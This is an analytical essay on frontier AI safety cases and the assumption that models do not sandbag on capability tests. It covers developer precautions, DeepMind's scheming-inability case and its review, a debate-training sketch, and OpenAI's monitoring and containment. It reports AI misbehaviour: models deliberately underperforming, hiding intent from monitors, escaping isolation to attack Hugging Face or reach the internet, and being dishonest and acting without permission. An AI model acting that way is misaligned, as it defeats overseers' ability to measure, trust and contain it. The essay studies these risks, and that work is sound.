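OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its users. It treated the agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. Because of the "High" classification, Fortune (2025) reported, the agent would refuse prompts that might be intended to help someone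 produce a bioweapon, and other systems would flag potentially unsafe requests for expert review. OpenAI took the same precaution with the thinking version of GPT-5 in August. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends the ChatGPT agent decision as an example for other developers to follow.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI adopted the precaution as a general policy before applying it to a particular model. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants break into practice systems, had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published that December, announced that OpenAI was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. It described training models to refuse clear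 abuse, monitoring that could block an answer or pass the request to a less capable model, and expert teams that would try to defeat all the defences together. It also promised a scheme to give vetted defenders extra access. Some of this work was already under way, so it is hard to tell how much the new policy changed.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, followed on February 5, 2026, and was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. The clearest change was that the promised access scheme began as a pilot, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. "High" describes how much harm the model might enable, although the headline makes the rating look like an award.

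On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended real systems and develop working attacks on them, all without human help. This time the precautions covered work inside the company. OpenAI paused any internal use of Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set up monitors that read its written reasoning and could trigger a review to interrupt dangerous activity.

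On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that, after further tests, the company believed Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release the model widely but limit its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. The precaution proved right within 25 days, and if OpenAI had waited for certainty, its staff could have spent that time using a Critical model under weaker controls.

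Astra is a good argument for acting early, but OpenAI's doubt about it was temporary, because more tests could settle the question. Anthropic similarly attributed its uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 to the time it takes to test a model near a threshold. But a developer that suspects sandbagging may never find out whether it is right, and would have to keep the precaution in place as long as the model is in use.

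Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 because it scored well, and judged that Claude Sonnet 4, whose scores had improved less, did not approach the threshold. This is sensible if both models did their best, but a model that sandbagged would score badly and so might never cause concern. OpenAI's December policy comes closest to solving this problem because it covers every new model, whatever its score. But it commits the company only to planning and evaluating on that basis, which is weaker than releasing every model with High safeguards. To guard against sandbagging, a developer would need a trigger that the model cannot influence, such as the amount of computing power used in training or the previous model having already reached the level.

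### Taking the assumption out of the argument

With safeguards against a false assumption, the main claim may eventually no longer depend on whether the assumption is true. The developer can then remove the assumption from the safety case.

Something like this happened to the disputed claim at Sizewell B. The reactor had a second protection system, built from simpler hardware. When experts could not agree on 1 in 10,000 for the software, engineers reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the hardware. Regulators accepted the weaker figure, so nobody had to settle the argument about 1 in 10,000. Extensive tests after licensing supported the weaker figure with high confidence.

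The team in the RobotCorp trial made a similar change. Its safety case began with the inability argument about scheming, which it had adopted from Google DeepMind. The team then added physical limits on the robots and checks on the AI agent's code, and assumed that the agent was misaligned, meaning it had aims its developers did not intend. Many doubts that would have defeated the inability argument alone now mattered much less. For example, if the agent had sandbagged, the checks could still catch harmful code because they examine what the agent writes rather than relying on its test scores.

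Barrett and colleagues concluded that there was "a strong case for removing the inability related branch", and they expect a future version of the safety case to leave it out. They could have kept it as extra support, but they noticed that their case relied on an argument they had elsewhere described as flawed. Keeping a weak argument also does some harm, because a hurried reader may count it as another reason to feel safe.

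The new version was still a plan. RobotCorp had not yet gathered the evidence for its safeguards, and several serious doubts about them remained. The agent's ability also still mattered in one respect, because the team decided how good the checks had to be by imagining an opponent who writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer but cannot tamper with the checking tools. RobotCorp can test its checks against such an opponent, but it could not test them against a vague claim that the agent lacks some ability. The test results may be too optimistic, however, if the real agent is far more capable than the imagined opponent.

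### Where worst-case treatment goes wrong

Imagining an opponent creates a problem for the whole approach, because the worst case may have no limit. An insulin pump cannot deliver more insulin than its reservoir holds, so engineers can work out the largest possible overdose. Nobody can set as clear a limit on the abilities a model might be hiding. If it could have any ability at all, no safeguard would be enough and the developer could never release it.

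In practice, developers stop at the next level of their own scale. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as ASL-3 and determined that it did not need the stricter ASL-4. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High but not as Critical. This keeps the precaution manageable, but a developer that rules out the higher level because of test scores is making another inability argument, one level up. A limit that does not depend on the model's cooperation is better. For example, an agent without internet access can do less damage than one with access, however capable it is, provided it cannot get around the restriction.

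A second difficulty is that combining several worst cases can rule out everything. Bishop and colleagues wanted engineers to use these conservative figures for the parts of a system in the safety case for the whole. Suppose a plant has ten parts, any of which could cause an accident by failing, and engineers are 99% confident that each fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. The bound on each part's chance of failing on a demand is about 1 in 100, so the bound for the plant is about 1 in 10. No regulator would accept that, even though the parts may all be excellent.

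Developers don't have to plan for every assumption to be false at once. If a safety case has ten unmonitorable assumptions, each with an independent 2% chance of being false, the chance that two or more are false is only about 1.6%. Safeguards that could cope with any one false assumption would be enough about 98% of the time. But some assumptions fail together. A model that deceives its testers could invalidate both its biology and its cyber test results, so the developer should treat the assumptions that these results are accurate as a single assumption and plan for both to be false.

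Caution about one hazard can also make another worse. Suppose engineers are unsure whether an insulin pump's blood sugar sensor is accurate. If they assume that it reads too high, they will set the pump to deliver less insulin, which protects patients from low blood sugar but exposes them to high blood sugar if the sensor is in fact correct. Assuming that it reads too low creates the opposite problem. Bishop and colleagues make a similar point mathematically, warning that beliefs that are conservative for one measure of reliability are not generally conservative for another.

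In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers use much of the same knowledge, so a filter that blocks every request to find a flaw in a program also blocks the people who want to repair it. OpenAI acknowledged in a December 2025 post that no system can completely prevent misuse without severely affecting defensive work, and Axios reported that OpenAI had warned that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate activity by mistake. Giving vetted defenders more access is a reasonable compromise, but the developer then relies on its vetting.

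Every safeguard brings assumptions of its own. Anthropic's testers found a small number of potentially effective ways around its classifiers, and the company then worked to close them. Outsiders may not even be able to check whether a safeguard exists. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the system card by someone who runs a website analysing AI companies' safety claims, criticises OpenAI for not saying whether it had put its High security controls in place. It adds that a claim to have done so would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

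The assumptions behind a safeguard can also fail, as they did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test that was supposed to keep them isolated. A plan that treated the agents as dangerous but relied on that isolation to contain them would still have failed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then isolated its test environments more strictly and added monitoring.

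Replacing one untested assumption with another is worthwhile if the new one is easier to test, and assumptions about safeguards often are. A developer can send a thousand harmful requests through a filter and count how many it stops, because the developer wrote the requests and knows they are harmful. But the developer has no comparable set of models known to have sandbagged without being trained to.

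The advantage shrinks if the safeguard depends on the model's honesty. OpenAI's monitors for Astra check the model's written reasoning. A sandbagging model might also keep signs of sandbagging out of that reasoning, so the monitors could fail in the case they are meant to cover. A limit on network access does not have this weakness, but it needs testing too, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

### Whether companies would hold back

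Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that AI companies will produce "high-assurance" safety cases for AI systems that outperform top human experts. Such a case would be a thorough, auditable argument that the company's activities carry very little risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. In early 2025, he suggested limiting this risk to about 0.25% over the company's whole life. He estimated that a company that built such a system within four years would have a less than 20% chance of producing a successful case.

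One of his reasons is security, since the company would have to protect its model from theft by the most capable states. The other is scheming. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that the evidence about scheming would turn out very favourable, and even then he could imagine lowering his estimate only to about 3%. Getting from 3% to 0.25% would require a further reduction of about twelvefold. Safeguards that assume the model is scheming might provide it, but he saw about a 40% chance that the company could not achieve even a tenfold reduction and stay competitive.

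He also doubts that a company would stop voluntarily if it could not make the safety case. He expects the pause would have to last many years, long enough for the company to lose its place at the frontier. He thinks a company more responsible than its rivals probably should not pause, because it could use its AI to reduce the risks they create. Where development will continue whatever the safety case concludes, he would often prefer plain risk analysis.

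In August 2026, OpenAI paused new training for two weeks and stopped internal work on Astra that lacked the stronger controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the slower pace to the Hugging Face attack and to preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. So a leading company accepted slower development before it was sure about the model. This only partly answers Greenblatt, who had expected short delays but doubted there would be a pause of years. A pause is also easier to justify after an attack than on a suspicion that nobody can confirm.

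A company can plan for the worst without a high-assurance case. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards because they could not complete the argument that their models were below a threshold. Greenblatt thinks cases for a less strict limit, such as 5%, are more feasible, and that a company could reasonably use safety cases to direct its own safety work. Reducing harm tenfold is worthwhile even if meeting the limit required a twelvefold reduction.

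A company under competitive pressure may install only the safeguards that are commercially acceptable and describe them as sufficient. In the example at the start of this section, a developer might choose the filter that stops nine attacks in ten because the better one would annoy too many customers. It should then record that the chance of a serious attack is 2% a year if the model sandbagged, which is twenty times its target. Someone with the authority to refuse the release should have to accept that figure before it goes ahead.

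## How published frontier AI safety arguments treat these assumptions

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. They drew the argument as a diagram, released the tests behind it and listed reasons to doubt it, which is more than most developers have done. Six outside reviewers then tried to refute it and published the results in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The closest work they knew of was METR's review of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

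### Two abilities and sixteen tests

DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacks at least one of them. The abilities are stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). If both claims hold, Gemini could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, so DeepMind does not have to show that it is aligned, which would be harder.

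The first branch relies on a comparison with employees. Companies already oversee their staff, and DeepMind argued that this has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company. A model under similar oversight would therefore need to be exceptionally stealthy.

The second branch relies on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to do something it shouldn't and then remove the traces. In another, it had to phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring system missed it. In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model could finish its task only if it realised that it had to change a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs.

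Gemini failed most of the awareness tests and did worse than people on the stealth tasks. However, current models succeeded 35% to 56% of the time in a test of whether they could steer a person's decision without being noticed. The reviewers thought this test measured persuasion more than stealth.

The second branch requires Gemini to lack only one of the two abilities, so it can still hold if one set of tests is wrong. But because sandbagging could invalidate both sets at once, this redundancy adds much less assurance than it would if the two doubts were independent.

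### The doubts DeepMind listed itself

The reviewers list 20 defeaters and note that DeepMind had already raised ten of them. Several of these ten concern oversight. A model might write code that its reviewers cannot follow, act faster than they can, or have more chances to do harm than any employee. The company might also check the model's work less carefully than a person's, because there is so much of it or checking is expensive.

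The rest concern the tests. They might be too hard or too specific for failure to be much evidence that the model lacks an ability, and DeepMind compared the model with very few people. The model might also have deliberately underperformed or recognised that it was being tested, and better tools might bring out abilities that the tests missed.

DeepMind deserves credit for publishing these doubts, since outsiders could then argue about them. But it didn't estimate how likely any of them was to be right, or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. It called the doubts important and said the safety case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean DeepMind had accepted the risk they posed, and objected that nobody can accept a risk without first assessing it.

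DeepMind limited the argument to Gemini's immediate successors within four months. It did not tie this limit to any measurable condition, and the passing of four months would not make it clearer whether Gemini had sandbagged.

### What the low scores support

The reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely the results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Good and Turing made the same comparison but expressed it as a ratio. The reviewers gave verbal grades instead because they thought any numbers would be highly subjective, and the tests overlapped too much to count separately.

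| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the aware behaviour that DeepMind's tasks measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

Support for the argument falls from moderate to weak at the step from the tests to real use. A model that understands its situation can still fail to change a configuration file because it gives up easily or uses tools badly. The reviewers also sketched a deployed system with eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve its work. DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model.

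The other components can give the model information it could not otherwise get. A model that could never work out which servers are unmonitored might read it in its instructions. A model with a memory could also piece together over many sessions what it could not learn in one, and most of the awareness tests lasted a single session.

"Weak" support means that the tests provide little evidence about whether Gemini has these abilities, not that it probably has them. The grades are also the judgment of two people, who found the exercise useful for thinking but its outputs "not directly useful".

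The review also has limits. It took about four person-months. DeepMind only clarified its main claim at the start and commented on a draft near the end, so documents the reviewers found missing may exist inside the company. One of the six reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, the method they applied, and some of their complaints are about form. For example, they objected that DeepMind had attached evidence directly to claims without a step explaining why it supported them. They also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, which DeepMind may not have intended it to meet.

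### Sandbagging in the DeepMind case

The reviewers complain that DeepMind gave no argument for ruling out sandbagging by Gemini, used no technique to counter it, and did not work out how the conclusion would change if it had happened. This detailed complaint is fairer than their broader one, that DeepMind gave no proof that Gemini had not sandbagged. Taken literally, the broader complaint sets too high a standard, because nobody knows how to prove this for any model.

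A developer can do all three without observing the assumption. The last probably takes the least work. DeepMind could have asked how much harm Gemini might do inside the company if its scores were far too low, and which controls would still work.

The reviewers write that the case "assumes the very capability absence it is trying to demonstrate". DeepMind could reply that Gemini could hardly sandbag all sixteen tests, because it has too little situational awareness to recognise them and fail them believably. But the evidence that Gemini has so little awareness comes from the same tests.

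Evidence from outside the tests could keep the argument from being circular, but the reviewers point out that DeepMind did not examine the model's internals or use methods designed to draw out hidden abilities.

### What a faulty update can show

The reviewers also challenged the first branch, with examples of people causing great harm under ordinary oversight without needing stealth. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

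DeepMind's diagram contains the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The CrowdStrike outage refutes that claim as written, because a single counter-example disproves "cannot". Knight Capital is less useful as a counter-example because its loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. The reviewers had to choose their own definition because DeepMind gave none.

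What accidents show about scheming is less clear. An accident can get past reviewers because nobody intends it and nothing about its author looks suspicious, whereas a schemer has to choose a harmful change and avoid attracting attention. But a schemer could disguise sabotage as this kind of mistake, which might take much less skill than DeepMind supposed. The examples also don't show how often such accidents happen. Engineers install enormous numbers of updates without causing a disaster, so a model that made random mistakes might take a very long time to cause one.

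A third example, which the reviewers mention only in passing, fits better. In 2008, a trader at the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on positions he had hidden from his managers. He acted deliberately and covertly, and the loss was far above the threshold. DeepMind might answer that he was unusually skilled at hiding trades because he had once worked in a department that checked them. The claim that only exceptional people get past oversight would then still hold, but "exceptional" would include a fairly junior trader who knew his employer's controls.

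None of these examples affects the second branch, because they provide no evidence about what Gemini can do. They still matter to the whole case, because if a model can cause severe harm without stealth, showing that Gemini lacks stealth does not show that it is safe.

The reviewers also described ways an AI system could cause harm without scheming. In one, a researcher tests an agent in an environment that is supposed to be isolated but has real credentials and an internet connection, and the agent establishes itself outside the company. Three months after they published this, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face. The incident suggests that a safety case limited to stealthy models leaves out an important kind of accident, though it is not evidence about Gemini because it involved another company's later models.

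### Training a model to be honest through debate

Once a model clearly has dangerous abilities, its developer has to argue that it will not cause harm even though it could. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by inventing results. All four writers worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Marie Buhl also worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

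The developer would train the model by having two copies of it debate the answer to a question. One copy breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A human judges the final point in dispute, and training rewards the copies based on that judgment. The rewards are meant to ensure that neither copy can do better by being dishonest.

The safety argument has four steps:

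- Training has brought both copies close to their best possible play.
- When they play that well, the model gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps the share of errors below a set limit.
- With errors below that limit, the system cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The last step requires a setting in which a few mistakes do little damage. Buhl and colleagues take the mathematics from earlier work by Paul Christiano. Let ρ be the most that a single bad decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions before the developer retrains the model, and *T* the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total shortfall compared with an aligned system is at most proportional to:

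ρ × *k* × √*T*

If a bad decision causes a loss of at most one unit and the developer retrains after every 100 decisions, the limit on the average loss after *T* decisions is 100/√*T* per decision, ignoring a constant factor. After 10,000 decisions the limit is one unit, which guarantees nothing because no decision can cause a larger loss. After 100 million decisions it is 0.01 units. If the worst decision could cause a loss of a thousand units, reaching 0.01 would take a million times as many decisions. The method is therefore unsuited to settings where one mistake could be catastrophic.

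To keep the stakes low, the developer would run one copy of the agent in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours, retrieve an output such as a research paper, and then reset the data centre. Another copy could talk to staff but not run code.

The first step of the argument is vulnerable to exploration hacking, a form of sandbagging in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training never rewards and strengthens them. For example, Bob might never use a good objection that he would rather humans did not know about. If this happens, low error rates in debate no longer show that the model is honest. So although the argument is designed for models too capable for inability arguments, it still assumes that the model does its best.

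Buhl and colleagues treat this assumption more openly than DeepMind did its own. They make it a requirement of the safety case, call it an exploration guarantee, and admit that nobody yet knows how to provide one. They suggest several lines of research. In one, the developer freezes Alice and keeps training Bob against her. If her rewards do not fall much, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. They also argue that the problem is better defined than scheming, because the developer only has to show that the model is not passing up large rewards, without defining a hidden aim.

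That seems right, and it would be progress. But the test with Alice and Bob works only if Bob tries his best, so the developer may need evidence that doesn't depend on either copy. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that developers will need new methods for looking inside models.

If the assumption is false, the isolated data centre would still limit what a dishonest agent could do directly, but it would not stop the agent from sending out a persuasive paper with a false result. Continued training might not catch the paper either, because the corrections come from the same debates.

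Evidence that debate works is mixed. It has helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but so far it has not helped when the difference in information was small or absent. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument from their sketch.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post dated September 28, 2026. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

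The post gives guidelines for writing a safety case and does not argue that any particular model is safe. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should stop rewarding models for cheating on tasks, attack their own test environments to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that would block further progress.

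A safety case written this way would rely heavily on the assumption that monitors can recognise misbehaviour from what a model writes and does. OpenAI addresses this assumption in several ways. First, under the guidelines, the automated graders that reward a model should not see its step-by-step reasoning. If they did, a model could earn rewards for reasoning that looked innocent, and might learn to hide its intentions. In Dewar's terms, this is a shaping action because it makes the assumption more likely to hold.

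In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI explains that it also evaluates, during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour. A model is easier to monitor if it writes down its plan to cheat than if it leaves the plan out. These tests are an indirect signal and have a common weakness, which is that testers can score a monitor only on misbehaviour they already know about.

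Some of the monitoring inspects a model's internal activity rather than what it writes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that do this at every token, or fragment of text, the model produces. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A well-designed expiry date also halts an activity when doubt remains. OpenAI estimated that the system added 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitored.

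OpenAI also prepares for the possibility that the monitors will fail. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". To test the isolation, it has teams of its strongest models try to escape.

Using models to test the isolation is sensible, but it again assumes that the models try their best. If they deliberately underperformed, the isolation would look stronger than it was. Human attackers would avoid this problem, though they may be less skilled. A containment argument still has an advantage over an inability argument, because a breach can leave traces in network records even if the model never reports it.

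### The treatments compared

The table takes two load-bearing assumptions from DeepMind's case and one from each of the others.

| Source | Load-bearing assumption | How the source treats it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Gemini case | The model did its best on the tests | Listed as a doubt but not argued; an informal limit of four months |
| DeepMind's Gemini case | People oversee AI at least as well as they oversee employees | Argued only, by analogy |
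| Buhl and colleagues' debate sketch | The model does not hold back in training | Left to future research; isolation and resets limit some of the harm if it is false |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Monitors can recognise misbehaviour | Watched indirectly through tests of the monitors; planned against through isolation |

OpenAI's treatment is the most practical, partly because its assumption is the easiest to test. Testers can plant misbehaviour and see whether a monitor notices. They can test human oversight the same way, as RobotCorp planned to do with harmful code, so DeepMind could have measured its second assumption instead of relying on a comparison with employees. It is much harder to think of a way to measure DeepMind's first assumption, or the one in the debate sketch, without the model's cooperation.

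The table also compares documents of different kinds. Recommending several treatments in guidelines is easier than carrying them out for one model and defending the result.

### Cases written after the system exists

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly use theirs to judge whether a finished model is safe to deploy, based on tests that found nothing wrong. The paper compares this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development. Test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence for their safety.

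They also note that AI researchers justify using safety cases by the method's record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Researchers who leave out the practices behind that record can no longer appeal to it.

The criticism fits DeepMind's case well. The external reviewers similarly complained that a case built on test scores omits how the company controls changes to the model, protects its tests from tampering, and assigns authority to stop a release. The criticism fits Buhl and colleagues' 2024 proposal for frontier safety cases less well, because they wanted developers to explain why a system was safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that this proposal briefly discusses the rest of a system's life. The debate sketch is also largely about training, though for a system that nobody has built.

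Tracking a model over its life could help with sandbagging. A developer that saved test scores throughout training might notice an ability that appeared and then vanished. It would also have a record of decisions that affect the assumption, such as whether graders could see the model's reasoning. A developer that writes its safety case only at release may have to reconstruct this history from memory.

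Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety argument that covers deceptive models and help with weapons, using evidence from before, during and after deployment. As an example of reducing risk, they cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method lowered the measured rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The models in that research also behaved better when they thought they were being tested, so some of the improvement could come from models getting better at recognising tests. Anyone using the result in a safety argument would have to address that possibility.

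OpenAI's September guidelines have the opposite gap, covering reinforcement learning but not deployment. OpenAI's November post comes closer to what Feakins and colleagues want, with separate stages for research, internal use and public release, and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

### Whether a published case has decided anything

One defence of these documents is that it is unfair to judge research sketches as if someone had used them to approve a release. This is plainly right for the debate sketch, because its details are hypothetical and its purpose is to identify which evidence is missing. The external reviewers also describe the gaps in DeepMind's case as typical of the field.

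The defence is weaker for DeepMind, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was a real product and its model card, the public summary of the model, cited the safety case. The card also reported that an experimental version had stayed below the company's alert thresholds. DeepMind's safety framework, published later, called its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers read all three documents and could not tell whether the safety case had supported the decision to deploy the model or was only research, and a reader of the model card would have had the same difficulty.

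Sketches can also influence decisions indirectly. Feakins and colleagues note that the definitions of a safety case in the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, two international reviews of AI safety research, came from early proposals of this kind. If a sketch leaves an assumption open because it is only a sketch, a company that copies its structure may leave the assumption open too.

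OpenAI based several decisions in 2026 on evidence about safety. In August it held back its largest planned training run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", then restarted the run on August 28. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, who explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

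The company also stopped training and testing its most capable models after September 20, when a model in training got through a gap in the network controls and reached the internet. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post.

The cancelled release and the 11-day halt followed bad results, which are easier to trust than good ones. If a model deceives users in a test, it is capable of deception, whether or not it was trying to look honest. The assumption about sandbagging matters when a developer wants to go ahead because the results are good. These decisions therefore show that OpenAI will act on evidence against a model, but not how it treats an unverified assumption in a model's favour.

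The August restart and every release that passes the new reviews are better places to look, because they are decisions to go ahead. In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced a safety-case process. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This is the clearest sign so far that safety cases could govern real decisions at a leading developer. To check whether an assumption such as "the model did not hold back" changed any of these decisions, an outsider would need to see the safety case for a particular model and the safeguards OpenAI would have chosen without that assumption.
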